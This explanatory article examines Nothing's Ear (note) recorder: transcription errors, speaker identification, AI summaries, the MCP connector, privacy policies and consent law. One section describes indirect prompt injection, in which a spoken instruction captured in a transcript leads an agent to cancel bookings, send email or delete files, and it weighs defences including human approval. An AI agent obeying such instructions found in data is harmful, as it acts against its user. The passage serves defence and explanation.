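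Running a speech detector first and discarding the sections without speech would help if colleagues left the case recording in an empty room, but the detector can also discard speech. When Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper on their own servers, it produced stray text for six of the ten clips without speech. Adding Silero, a widely used detector, eliminated the stray text but raised the error rate on whispered messages from 10.1% to 51.4%. With another detector, TEN, the error rate on whispered messages was only 10.7%, but two of the ten clips without speech still produced text.

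Developers can also train a recogniser to output nothing when nobody speaks. Zolkepli found that one Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on audio without speech, produced words on only 17% of the room-noise clips. But it also recovered just 41% of test phrases spoken by people or synthetic voices, compared with 70% for OpenAI's model. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both silence and synthetic recordings of the phrases it tends to invent, to teach it when each phrase was actually spoken. The best version produced words on 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 83% of the test phrases, but it still produced words on 48% of real recordings of other sounds without a voice.

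Newer software can also invent words by inserting names and terms it was told to expect. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) explains that developers can supply these, and advises them to check that the model does not insert any that nobody said. Nothing's Essential app will sync with the owner's calendar, so the company could use the names of invited colleagues as hints. That should improve the spelling of names, but the transcript might then name someone nobody mentioned. The company has not announced such a feature.

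In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (2026), Mei, Choi and colleagues, including several researchers from the 2024 study, again looked at people with aphasia. They called for tests that involve the affected communities and keep up with rapidly changing software. A buyer who pauses often would do well to try the Ear (note) on their own speech, because a low average error rate reveals little about this risk.

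### Who spoke when

Working out who said the words involves two tasks. Diarization splits the recording by speaker without knowing who the speakers are, so its output is "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on. Speaker identification attaches a known person's name to a voice. A common method goes through these steps:

1. A speech detector marks the parts of the recording in which someone is talking.
2. A neural network converts each short piece of speech into a voiceprint, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network to give similar lists for the same person, whatever the person says, and different lists for different people.
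3. The software groups pieces with similar voiceprints. Each group becomes one anonymous speaker, which completes the diarization.
4. To find a name, the software compares the group's voiceprint with stored voiceprints of known people. Storing one for this purpose is called enrolment. If the best match is close enough, the group gets that person's name.

A usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

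similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions, and near 0 if they have little in common. Take an invented example with only three numbers per voice. Maya's enrolled voiceprint is (3, 1, 2) and Lena's is (1, 3, 0). Maya now speaks in a meeting, and the software computes (2, 1, 2):

similarity to Maya = 11 / (3.74 × 3) ≈ 0.98

similarity to Lena = 5 / (3.16 × 3) ≈ 0.53

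Maya is clearly the better match. But suppose only Lena had enrolled. ThyVoice, a system that Vispute and colleagues built at their company, Foyer, accepts a match at 0.5 or above. At that threshold, Maya's words would appear under Lena's name. A stricter threshold would prevent this mistake but also reject Lena more often when she had a cold or sat far from the microphone.

Researchers score the splitting of a recording by its diarization error rate. *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026) gives the standard definition, which dates from a 2003 evaluation by the US standards agency NIST:

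diarization error rate = (missed speech + false speech + speaker confusion) / total speech time

Missed speech is talk that the software overlooks, false speech is noise or silence that it treats as talk, and speaker confusion is talk that it gives to the wrong person. Say that a meeting contains 50 minutes of speech. The software misses 2 minutes, adds 1 minute of false speech and gives 5 minutes to the wrong people:

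(2 + 1 + 5) / 50 = 16%

The error rate is based on time, so short replies hardly affect it. Attributing "I'll do it", which takes about a second to say, to the wrong colleague would add 0.03 percentage points to the rate for this meeting, but could put a task on the wrong person's list.

In *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (2025), Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues tested five systems on 196.6 hours of speech in several languages. The best, from PyannoteAI, had a diarization error rate of 11.2%. Missed speech caused the most errors, followed by confusion between speakers, especially when there were many of them. The MS-Bench tests allowed half a second of tolerance where one speaker stops and another starts, and error rates ranged from 11.0% to 39.5%. Vispute and colleagues allowed no tolerance, and their best component had error rates of 18.3% on the office meetings, 29.5% with added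 noise and 68.2% on the dinner parties.

Language and the choice of components also matter. On recordings in Bengali, *Bengali-Loop* (2026) reports a rate of 40.1% for a ready-made system from the pyannote project. Two simpler systems that combined a speech detector, voiceprints and grouping, much like the first three steps above, had rates of 61.5% and 73.7%.

The app must then match the words to the speakers. Many systems recognise the words and distinguish the speakers separately, then combine the results by time. If the system marks a change of speaker slightly late, it attributes the first words of a reply to the previous speaker. In all seven systems that He and colleagues studied, the rate of wrong attributions was 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points higher near a change of speaker, although the words were no less accurate there.

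Using one model to both transcribe speech and identify who is speaking seems to help. He et al. compared Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, which does both, with a combination of two separate programs, pyannote and Qwen3-ASR. Their diarization error rates were almost the same, at 18.0% and 17.4%. Counting words attributed to the wrong speaker as errors raised the word error rate from 27.9% to 29.4% for the single model, and from 35.0% to 43.3% for the combination.

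In its guide, OpenAI directs developers who need speaker labels to an older model, GPT-4o Transcribe Diarize, instead of the new GPT-Transcribe. So Nothing may have to choose between the most accurate transcription and the best speaker labels.

### Whose voice Voice ID recognises

Nothing's promised summaries will use "speaker identification and Voice ID" and mark what the owner said, according to Gangwar. The company has not explained how the two features differ or whose voices the app will enrol. Marking the owner's words suggests that it will enrol at least the owner's voice. The other people in a meeting might stay "Speaker 2" and "Speaker 3" until the owner types in their names.

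The app might also recognize colleagues' voices from one meeting to the next. To do that, it would need their voiceprints, and some laws apply stricter rules to these than to ordinary recordings. The company has not said whether a colleague would have to agree and record a sample, or whether typing a name over "Speaker 2" would create a lasting voiceprint. It also has not said where the app would store voiceprints or how anyone could delete one.

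A phone call between two people may not need a voiceprint. If the earbuds save the caller and the wearer as separate tracks, the app can identify the wearer's words by their track. If several people are on the other end, their voices share one track, and the app has to separate them as it would in a meeting.

In a meeting, Voice ID could mislabel people with similar voices if the software groups them together before matching voices to names. If it puts Maya and Lena in the same group, both get the same label, however good Maya's enrolled voiceprint is. If Maya owns the device, Lena's promises could then appear as Maya's. All seven systems that He and colleagues tested were more likely to assign words to the wrong speaker when two voices were more alike, even though the analysis left out overlapping speech. The correlations were modest, between 0.25 and 0.32, so similarity was only one of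 several causes of confusion.

When Maya and Lena talk at once, a voiceprint made from their mixed speech may match neither of them. In tests by He and colleagues, the systems detected somebody speaking during 71% to 93% of overlapping speech, but attributed only 31% to 63% of it to the correct person. Some services also return just one speaker for each word or segment, so an app gets no direct sign that two people were talking.

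The damage can carry over into later meetings. On 20 of the office meetings, Vispute and colleagues compared voiceprints made from clean speech with voiceprints that included overlapping speech. They counted errors in both words and speakers, and required each person to keep the same identity across all the meetings. The error rate was 41.4% with the clean voiceprints and 67.8% with the mixed ones. The rates were nearly equal when each meeting was scored separately, before identities were matched, so the mixed voiceprints had mainly harmed the system's ability to recognise people again.

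Without prior enrolment, software can also count one person as several. Vispute and colleagues' full set of office meetings had 12 speakers. PyannoteAI's voiceprint matching produced 14 identities when combined with AssemblyAI's transcripts, 26 with Deepgram's, 71 with OpenAI's and 75 with PyannoteAI's own. The matching was the same each time, so differences in how the speakers had been split beforehand were enough to produce very different counts. ThyVoice, whose developers ran the comparison, produced 14. A system with a count close to 12 could still have merged two people and split another.

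Identifying speakers consistently across a recording was harder at the dinner parties than in the clean office meetings. At the dinner parties, ElevenLabs had an error rate of 44.3% for words and speakers within each section of a recording, but 74.2% when it had to give each guest the same identity across sections. In the office meetings, the rate rose only from 33.6% to 36.1%. Recognising colleagues from one quiet meeting to the next may therefore be feasible, but these recordings came from single sessions, so they don't show whether a voiceprint still works months later.

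Deliberately enrolling the owner's voice should avoid some of these errors. The owner could read a few sentences into the case in a quiet room, which would give the app a clean voiceprint without overlapping speech. For each group of speech in a meeting, the app would then only have to check whether the speaker was the owner, which is easier than recognising everyone. The owner would still have to name the other three colleagues by hand, perhaps after replaying parts of the recording to identify each voice.

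## What the app does with transcripts, and where they go

The transcript in the Essential app has a name or number beside each remark, and it may contain mistakes. A language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, can then turn the transcript into summaries and tasks. Suppose Maya owns the Ear (note) and Lena says during the office-move meeting, "I'll ring the removal firm on Thursday, if the landlord has confirmed the date." The app could lose who made the promise, what she promised to do, the day or the condition.

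### One promise in four places

Gangwar reports that Nothing has announced summaries, a task list, briefs before meetings and a search function called Ask Essential. The company has not explained how it built them, but note-taking apps generally work in similar ways.

To produce a summary, an app gives the model the transcript and instructions on what to include. The model writes new sentences instead of copying old ones, so the summary is readable but can lose or change meaning. For example, "Lena will ring the removal firm on Thursday" is short and clear but leaves out the landlord. An hour of conversation is roughly 10,000 words, so a one-page summary has to omit nearly all of it, and the model has to predict what Maya will want to know later.

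For the task list, the model looks for promises and requests and notes who should do what by when. The company says the app will gather tasks from all the owner's conversations into one list, so the app has to work out that "ring the removal firm" on Monday and "call the movers" on Wednesday are the same job, and that "I spoke to them this morning" means it is done. Otherwise Maya will see the job twice, or keep seeing it after Lena has done it. It is unclear whether the list will include everyone's tasks or only the owner's.

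To prepare a brief, the app starts with the owner's calendar. If the group meets again on Friday, the app can look up the meeting's title and guest list, find earlier notes that seem related, and have the model write a few lines on what to prepare, which might include a reminder to ask Lena about the call.

Ask Essential is supposed to answer questions from the owner's notes, recordings and voice memos. Rereading months of transcripts for each question would be slow and expensive, so this kind of search usually splits them into short passages beforehand. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists, and gives them to the model. If Maya asks who is dealing with the movers, the search can find Lena's sentence even though it doesn't contain the word "movers". If the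 search finds the wrong passages, the model may still use them to write an answer that sounds confident.

Here is what could happen to Lena's promise if the transcript attributes it to Maya, or if the summary omits it:

| Function | Correct result | Transcript attributes it to Maya | Summary omits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | Lena will ring the firm on Thursday if the landlord confirms | Maya will ring the firm | No mention of the call |
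| Task list | A task for Lena | A task for Maya | Correct if the app reads the transcript, missing if it reads only the summary |
| Friday's brief | Ask Lena about the call | Report on your call | Correct or missing, for the same reason |
| Ask Essential | "Lena is ringing them" | "You are ringing them" | Correct or missing, for the same reason |

A wrong name in the transcript is likely to reach all four functions. An omission from the summary spreads only if the other functions rely on the summary. Searching hundreds of meetings would be faster and less expensive using summaries, which is a reason to design the app that way. The company has not said which text each function uses, or whether correcting a name in the transcript also corrects the tasks and briefs already made from it.

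### How often summaries and tasks are wrong

Nobody has published error figures for the Essential app, but researchers at three companies that make meeting software published relevant tests of general-purpose AI models in 2026.

The test closest to Lena's case comes from the note-taking company Otter.ai. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) used AI to invent 160 organisations, with staff, projects, emails and meetings, and had synthetic voices speak the dialogue. Because the facts were invented, they knew who had promised what. They tested two systems on 238 of the meetings, one built from OpenAI's models and the other from Google's Gemini models. The table shows how well each system named the person responsible for the tasks it listed, where 1 is a perfect score.

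| What the system received | OpenAI | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The meeting's audio | 0.485 | 0.069 |
| The audio and its own output from earlier meetings | 0.504 | 0.071 |
| All of this, plus voice samples, names, slides and emails | 0.690 | 0.630 |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the OpenAI system got partial credit for partly correct names and the Gemini system did not. The differences between rows are more informative. With only the audio, a system had to work out people's names from what they called each other. Adding its output from earlier meetings made almost no difference, while adding the voice samples and work documents helped a lot. In one case, the OpenAI system first gave a task to "Bevan", who didn't exist, and then to "Devin", who didn't exist either, when it had the earlier meetings. It identified the right person, Devon Ashby, only when it had everything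 available.

This could be a problem for the Ear (note), because a growing collection of past meetings is the only extra information every owner will have. The calendar could supply names, but the app may have no samples of colleagues' voices. Both systems scored well below perfect even with all the extra information.

The figures for real conversations could be better or worse, because AI wrote the dialogue, the synthetic voices could sound as if they were reading aloud, and the documents had no typing errors. Porada and colleagues do not claim that their numbers apply to natural recordings. The text was fairly realistic, though. People shown a real and an invented excerpt side by side identified the invented one only 56% of the time. The score also covers only the tasks that a system listed, so a promise the system missed completely would not lower its score.

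Summaries are harder to score, because two good ones can include different details. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested three OpenAI models for Cisco's Webex software. The models summarised 34 city council meetings, 58 White House press briefings and 22 private meetings, and AI judges compared the claims in each summary with a reference version. GPT-5.1 scored highest on coverage, with 0.942 out of 1. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini had the highest average accuracy, 0.583, but the differences in accuracy between the models were small enough to be due to chance.

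AI models also drafted the reference versions, so a summary could lose points for a true detail that the reference lacked. The score therefore doesn't mean that 42% of the statements in these summaries were false. The press briefings were especially hard to summarise accurately, and they have little in common with a conversation between four colleagues about furniture. The gap between the two scores is still plausible, because a summary can mention nearly every topic and get details wrong in many of them.

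Zhong and colleagues also report that, over two months, the share of positive ratings from Webex users rose from roughly 69% to 81% for meeting notes and from roughly 78% to 82% for tasks. But users can't mark a summary down for an omission they haven't noticed.

The best comparison for Ask Essential is a Microsoft study of questions about meetings, *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi et al., 2026). It tested three models on transcripts of 20 design, academic and parliamentary meetings. Another AI system wrote questions that a participant might naturally ask, and asked more of the kinds that the models answered badly. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and a score of 3 or less on either counted as a failure. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%.

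Everyday questions should cause fewer failures. In a separate comparison, the failure rate was 7.1% when the system searched for difficult questions and 2.9% when it chose them at random. These models also aren't the latest. But each model was given the right transcript, while Ask Essential will first have to find it among months of recordings, and its transcripts will contain recognition errors.

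More than 60% of the failures were overconfident paraphrases, numbers with no basis in the transcript, or words attributed to the wrong speaker. An overconfident paraphrase turned Lena's "if the landlord has confirmed" into an unconditional promise. This error is easy to miss because the rest of the sentence is right.

### Checking a summary against the recording

Some note-taking apps link each line of a summary to the moment in the recording it came from. If Maya sees a task under her name that she doesn't remember accepting, she can tap it to hear what Lena said, including the condition about the landlord if the clip is long enough. This check takes seconds, but Maya will only do it if she suspects a mistake or checks routinely.

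A link doesn't help a reader find an omission, because a point left out of the notes has no line to tap. The best evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where similar software drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients. In the audits that *One note in three* (2026) compares, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. In one of those audits, five products each drafted notes from the same 14 simulated consultations, and 76% of the errors were omissions. In a separate trial with real patients, doctors reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. Medical notes need more detail than notes on an office move, so the shares may differ for the Ear (note).

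Having a second AI system check the summary may not solve this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes "omission blindness" in AI judges that check clinical notes. The judges can verify what a note contains but overlook missing information.

The company has not promised links from summaries to the audio. Gangwar describes the six main features without mentioning such links, though the app could still have them. Android Authority reported that Essential Space, the company's existing app for saved notes, at first produced only summaries and key points from long voice recordings and later added full transcripts. With a transcript, Maya could search for "removal" and find a promise that the summary had left out. But she couldn't tell from the text alone whether the software had misheard "Thursday".

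During a recording on some Nothing phones, Essential Space also lets the owner press a key to highlight an important moment for the summary. The company has not announced the same function for the RECORD button on the new case, but if the button had it, Maya could press it when Lena made her promise.

### What Pei means by a context layer

Pei's "hardware context layer for AI" would collect information about its owner's life and supply it to AI assistants. According to Schenck's summary of Pei's November essay, assistants currently miss things like the good ideas that people never take the time to share with them. Keverenge reported that Pei sees Nothing eventually becoming a hardware platform for several AI agents.

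An ordinary recorder, by contrast, only stores files. One of them may contain Lena's promise, but an assistant can't use it until somebody uploads the file or gives the assistant access.

An AI model's "memory" can mean either what the model learned in training, which would not include Monday's meeting, or notes that an assistant saves from earlier chats with the user, usually on the servers of the company that runs it. If Maya switched to another company's assistant, she might not be able to transfer those notes. A context layer, if it worked as Pei describes, would give the new assistant access to the same meeting records as the old one.

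By this definition, most of what Nothing has announced is a searchable archive with its own AI functions. Android Authority's *Nothing's latest tweaks to Essential Space bring more context* (2025) reports that Essential Memory adds context to items saved in Essential Space, but this feature also works within Nothing's own software. Only the MCP connector would make the Ear (note) a context layer for other companies' assistants.

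### What the MCP connector passes on

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard by which AI tools reach outside data and services. If Maya wanted another company's assistant to write to the removal firm, a typical connection would work like this:

1. Maya signs in and allows the assistant to connect to the Essential app.
2. The connector sends the assistant a list of the requests it accepts, such as searching transcripts or adding a task.
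3. Maya asks the assistant to draft an email about the move.
4. The assistant's model chooses a suitable request, perhaps a search for "removal firm".
5. The connector returns the matching text, and the model reads it together with Maya's question.

According to Gangwar, owners will be able to sync their tasks with other AI tools and share voice recordings, notes and transcripts with them. One of those tools might therefore receive a whole conversation when it needed only a date.

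With most such connections, the user chooses which tools to connect and can disconnect them later. Many assistants ask for permission before they make a request. The company has not described the controls for its connector. Maya would want to know whether she can share one meeting without giving access to the whole archive, and whether a connected assistant can change or delete her notes or only read them.

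Disconnecting an assistant stops further requests but doesn't retrieve the text the assistant has already received. That text is subject to the storage and training rules of the company that runs the assistant, and deleting the recording from the Essential app would not delete the company's copy. The copy also contains the words of colleagues who may never have used that assistant.

### When an agent obeys the transcript

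A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it can mistake one for the other. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in a document, web page or other outside source that the model will later read. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) considers this particularly dangerous with MCP, because the protocol brings outside material into the model's context that agents often treat as authoritative.

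With a recorder, the outside source could be anyone within range of the microphones. A visitor or a video playing in the room could speak an instruction meant for an AI agent. If Maya asked an agent weeks later to sort out her tasks, it would read that instruction too. An agent that can only write text might produce a strange summary, but one that can also send emails or delete files could do real damage.

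Even without an attacker, if one colleague says "Cancel the van" to another, an agent with access to the booking might take it as an order to itself.

One defence is to mark the transcript clearly as data. In a version tested in *INFUSE* (2026), the developer puts a label before and after all outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions from untrusted data. This is worth doing, but the warning is just another instruction, which the model may not follow reliably. Filters that look for suspicious phrases are even weaker, because attackers can disguise the wording, as *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) explains.

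The same paper lists human approval for sensitive operations among the defences. This is the most important protection for someone like Maya, because it still works when the model has been manipulated. The agent can suggest cancelling the van, but the booking system won't receive the request until she agrees. This protects her only if she reads what she is approving. Essential Space already asks owners to confirm before it turns a reminder into a to-do. The company has not said whether actions through the MCP connector will need similar confirmation.

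### Where the recordings may go

Nothing's general privacy policy was last updated in December 2025, almost a year before the company previewed the Ear (note). The policy and the company's existing services suggest how the new app will work, but they don't confirm it.

Recordings will probably leave the phone, judging by Nothing's other services. Essential Space analyses screenshots and voice memos in the cloud, meaning on a company's servers, according to an earlier Android Authority review. Essential Voice, a dictation feature on some Nothing phones, uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to convert speech to text, according to Nothing's *Privacy Policy* (2025). The Essential app could work differently, since Hall's report doesn't specify where processing happens.

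Nothing added cloud backup to Essential Space in April 2026, according to Android Authority's *Nothing upgrades Essential Space with a feature it should've had ages ago* (2026). Owners can turn the backup off in the app's settings, but doing so would not necessarily stop the app from sending recordings to a server for transcription.

In its announcement of the backup, Nothing said that it uses Google's cloud infrastructure and handles the data in line with GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It added, "Only you can access your Essential Space content through your account." As worded, this means other customers can't open Maya's recordings through her account, but it doesn't rule out access by Nothing or Google. End-to-end encryption would prevent that access because only Maya's devices would hold the key, but Nothing doesn't mention it in the announcement. It would also be hard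 to combine with cloud transcription, since a server normally needs readable audio to transcribe it.

Essential Space's backup is limited to 2.15 gigabytes, enough for about 19 hours of uncompressed speech at 115 megabytes an hour. Someone who records every meeting could fill it within a few weeks, so the new app will need a higher limit, compressed audio or a way to delete old recordings.

The privacy policy sets no fixed period for keeping voice data. The company keeps personal data for as long as its "proper business needs" require, then deletes or anonymises it. It may store the data outside the UK and the European Economic Area, including in countries with weaker data protection laws, and says it uses safeguards such as standard contracts for such transfers. If another company bought Nothing, the buyer could also get customers' data.

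Nothing's *Product Data Information* (2025), a notice required by the EU's Data Act, gives more specific retention periods, but none applies to recordings. For example, Nothing keeps cloud data from Nothing X, its app for managing earbuds, for two years by default. The section on earbuds covers only about 32 kilobytes of data, such as battery level and connection status. An hour of uncompressed speech takes up about 3,600 times as much space, so the notice clearly wasn't written for earbuds with a recorder.

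Customers have a right to ask Nothing to delete their personal data, and the company promises to respond to inquiries within 30 days. When someone asks it to delete a whole phone account, it removes the associated data in a monthly cycle. Maya can't tell from this whether deleting one recording in the Essential app also deletes the transcript, summary, tasks, backup and any voiceprints, or whether she has to delete each of them herself.

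Nothing's clearest commitment on AI training is in an addendum for residents of US states with comprehensive privacy laws, such as California. In it, the company states that it doesn't collect, use or sell personal information to train AI systems, "except where specifically disclosed and with appropriate consent where required by law", which leaves room for a later change. The main policy contains no such commitment, so a customer in London doesn't have this written assurance, and it allows the company to use personal data to improve and develop its products. This is not evidence that the company trains AI on recordings.

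Nothing's documents are also inconsistent about voices. The main policy lists "voice data" among the information the company may collect, while the US addendum has "NO" for both audio and biometric information, which includes voiceprints. The addendum covers the previous 12 months, and the company may not have counted speech sent to Microsoft for transcription. The company will have to revisit its answer on voiceprints if Voice ID sends them to its servers.

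A privacy notice can be much more specific than this. The notice for Minute, the UK government's note-taking service, names Microsoft and ElevenLabs as transcription providers, Google as the provider of the model that writes the minutes, and Amazon's UK servers as the host. It rules out using recordings, transcripts or minutes to train AI models, and has a section for people who are recorded but don't use the service. The notice isn't quite finished, since the entry for Google still contains a drafting note about confirming the region. But a similar page for the Essential app would answer most of the questions above.

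### Pei's answer on privacy

"It's a very sensitive space," Pei told Bloomberg, adding that the company had been "extra careful to not take any risks", as Keverenge relayed.

Pei mentioned legal advice, privacy certifications and a London security team. These are sensible precautions, but readers can learn little from them about how the product handles recordings. Legal advice depends on the question and the country, and Pei specified neither. Having a security team in London doesn't mean the servers are there. The team's location also matters less than its authority and methods, such as whether it can delay a launch or whether it tests the app by trying to break in.

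A certification usually means that an outside auditor has checked part of an organisation against a written standard. ISO/IEC 27001, a common one, covers how an organisation manages information security, including how it assesses risks and controls access to its systems. A company could hold that certificate for its online shop alone, so the certificate may not cover a recording app. A company that met the standard could still keep recordings for years or use them to train AI, if its policies and the law allowed it.

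Without the names of Nothing's certifications, a buyer can't tell which of these matters an auditor examined, or whether the audit covered the Ear (note). If Maya knew the standard, the auditor and the date, she could ask for the certificate and read its scope, which lists the products and services the auditor checked.

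## Consent of the people recorded

Lena never bought an Ear (note) or accepted Nothing's terms, but if Maya records the office-move meeting, Lena's voice goes wherever the recording goes. Whether Maya has treated her properly depends on notice, consent and legality, which are easy to confuse. Lena has notice if she can tell that a recording is running, and she consents if she agrees to it. The recording is legal if the law permits it, whatever Lena knows or wants. Each can be present without the other two:

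| Situation | Notice | Consent | Legality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In Berlin, Lena sees the recording light and objects, but Maya keeps recording | Yes | No | No |
| In Chicago, Lena tells Maya that any app may learn her voice, and months later one does so without telling her | No | Yes | No, because Illinois requires written information and a written release |
| In New York, Maya secretly records a phone call with Lena, who is also in New York | No | No | Yes |

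Consent can also be narrower than the recorder assumes. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant and reached an AI voice agent made by the company SoundHound. She had heard that the call would be recorded, but argues that this didn't tell her a separate AI company was receiving her words and using them for its own purposes. If she is right, telling people "I'm recording this" may not be enough to get their consent to everything the Essential app does. Lena could agree to Maya keeping notes and still object to a voiceprint, or to Maya sharing the transcript with another company's assistant.

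### What the button and the lights tell other people

The main safeguard reported so far is that the user has to press a button to record. *Nothing unveils AI earbuds that record phone calls, face-to-face conversations* (2026) cites CNET's point that this makes recording more visible to people nearby.

Requiring a button press does help prevent recordings that the user didn't request. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* covers a user who alleges that Meta's AI glasses recorded several conversations although he had not spoken the trigger words. Apple's latest watches raise a different problem. Keverenge noted that their Live Rewind feature can retrieve the previous 15 seconds of conversation, so the wearer may decide to keep people's words after they have spoken. If the Ear (note) case records only after a button press and stores no earlier audio, it avoids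 both problems.

But this mostly stops the device from recording on its own, and Lena may need protection from Maya, its owner. Maya could press the button in the corridor, where Lena wouldn't see her do it, and walk in with the case in her bag. A colleague who arrives ten minutes late also misses the button press and has to rely on the light.

The company has not explained what the red and green lights on the case mean, whether either stays on throughout a recording, or whether the owner can switch them off. On Nothing's earlier Ear (3) case, a green light could mean that the owner had opened a voice assistant, so even someone who knows the company's products might misread the lights on the new case.

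Research suggests that people often miss similar lights. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee et al., 2015) tested whether people noticed the small light beside a laptop's webcam. Only 45% noticed it while working on the computer, and 5% while doing a paper task in front of it. A more prominent on-screen signal raised those figures to 93% and 59%. A meeting is probably more like the paper task, because people look at each other and their notes. But an aluminium box in the middle of a table is more conspicuous than a webcam and might prompt someone to ask what it is.

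Bystanders can notice a recording light without understanding it. In *Beyond LED Status Lights* (2018), Koelle, Wolf and Boll asked designers to find alternatives to the small lights on body-worn cameras, on the hypothesis that bystanders find such lights hard to notice, understand and trust. They relied on design sessions and expert evaluations, which don't measure how often bystanders misunderstand a light. If software can turn the light off during recording, even an expert can't take an unlit light as proof that nothing is being recorded.

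GeekRadar pointed out on 25 November that a caller in another city can't see a light on the case, and that the preview had not established how that person would find out about the recording. The caller could hear a spoken announcement. Nothing's cheaper Ear (3a) earbuds announce call recordings aloud, and Android Central reports that they notify participants in meetings too. It would be surprising if the Ear (note) lacked this feature, but the company has not confirmed that it is included.

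An announcement also gives the other person a chance to object or hang up. Some AI note-takers also let every participant pause or stop the transcription, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*. The Ear (note) case may unintentionally offer similar control, because anyone at the table can press its button, though they might feel rude doing so, especially if the case belongs to their manager.

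### One participant's permission, or everyone's

US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2511) makes it a crime to intentionally use a device to intercept a phone call or private conversation. It exempts anyone who takes part in the conversation or has one participant's prior consent. Under this law, Maya can record her own conversation without anyone else's consent. She loses the exemption if her purpose is to commit a crime or a tort, a civil wrong for which someone could sue her.

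According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*, the federal rule does not override stricter state rules. The article lists New York, Texas and Washington, DC, among the places that require only one participant's consent.

California has one of the strictest recording laws. Section 632 of its Penal Code forbids recording a "confidential communication" without the consent of all parties. A conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party wants to keep it among the participants, as they would in a private meeting about redundancies. The definition excludes public gatherings, such as a speech in a park, and any situation in which the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record them.

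For calls involving a mobile or cordless phone, section 632.7 requires everyone's consent even if the conversation isn't confidential. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021) that the rule applies to people on the call as well as to outsiders. Anyone recorded illegally can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual loss, whichever is greater.

In the UK, a participant who records a conversation for private use generally commits no offence. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 bans unauthorised interception, which means making a communication available, during its transmission, to somebody other than the sender or intended recipient. Maya is an intended recipient of her own call, so recording it for herself is not interception. Data protection law also exempts purely personal or household activities, which would normally include recording a grandparent's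 stories.

The office-move meeting is different, because Maya is recording it for work. Her employer will usually be responsible for the recording, and must have a lawful reason for it, tell people what it collects and why, and respond if Lena asks for a copy of her data. Consent is one possible lawful reason, but the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, warns employers that it is often a poor one, because workers may not feel free to refuse. So in a British office, the law may require that Lena be told about the recording but not that she consent to it. Clegg (2026), in *Smart wearables challenge UK privacy laws through invisible surveillance*, describes smart glasses as testing the limits of UK privacy law in schools and workplaces. A recorder that looks like an earbud case raises a similar problem.

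Under Section 201 of Germany's Criminal Code, recording another person's non-public speech without authority is punishable by up to three years in prison. Taking part in the conversation does not exempt Maya. The section also covers using such a recording or making it accessible to a third party, so sharing it with another company's assistant could be a further offence. Prosecution normally requires a complaint from the person recorded. Someone who sees the recorder and keeps talking may have implicitly consented, so clear notice is especially valuable in Germany.

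### Illinois and voiceprints

Recording laws deal with the words people speak. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 deals with measurements of their bodies, and it names voiceprints explicitly. Before a private company or individual collects Lena's voiceprint, they must:

- tell her in writing that they are collecting or storing it;
- tell her in writing why, and for how long;
- get a written release from her, which can be electronic.

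Anyone who holds voiceprints must also publish a policy for deleting them within three years of last contact with the person. Lena can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation, or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Illinois amended the law in 2024 so that repeatedly collecting the same person's voiceprint by the same method counts as one violation.

The Illinois act is much stricter than the recording rules because it requires a written release. A clear announcement at the start of a meeting could satisfy California's section 632 if everyone stays and talks, but it would not satisfy the Illinois act.

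### The lawsuits against AI note-takers

American courts are deciding how these older rules apply to software that records, transcribes and learns from conversations. The best-known case began on 15 August 2025 with *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025). That February, Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, had joined a Zoom meeting where another participant used Otter Notetaker, which joins online meetings and transcribes them.

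Brewer alleges that Otter usually asks only the host for permission. If the host has linked an Otter account to the meeting software, Otter may not ask anyone. Brewer also alleges that Otter trains its models on the conversations and tells its customers to get any permission needed from their co-workers. Judges later combined this case with three similar ones.

Otter argued that it only provides a service at the direction of its customers. In April 2026 it also argued that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that they disclosed anything private, according to MLex's *Otter.ai files reply in support of dismissing US privacy claims* (2026). MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reported on 13 August that Judge Eumi Lee had nonetheless let the main claims under federal wiretap law, California's recording law and the Illinois voiceprint law go forward.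 Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them. Several plaintiffs had also failed to show a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The plaintiffs still have to prove those allegations, so the ruling does not mean that Otter broke the law.

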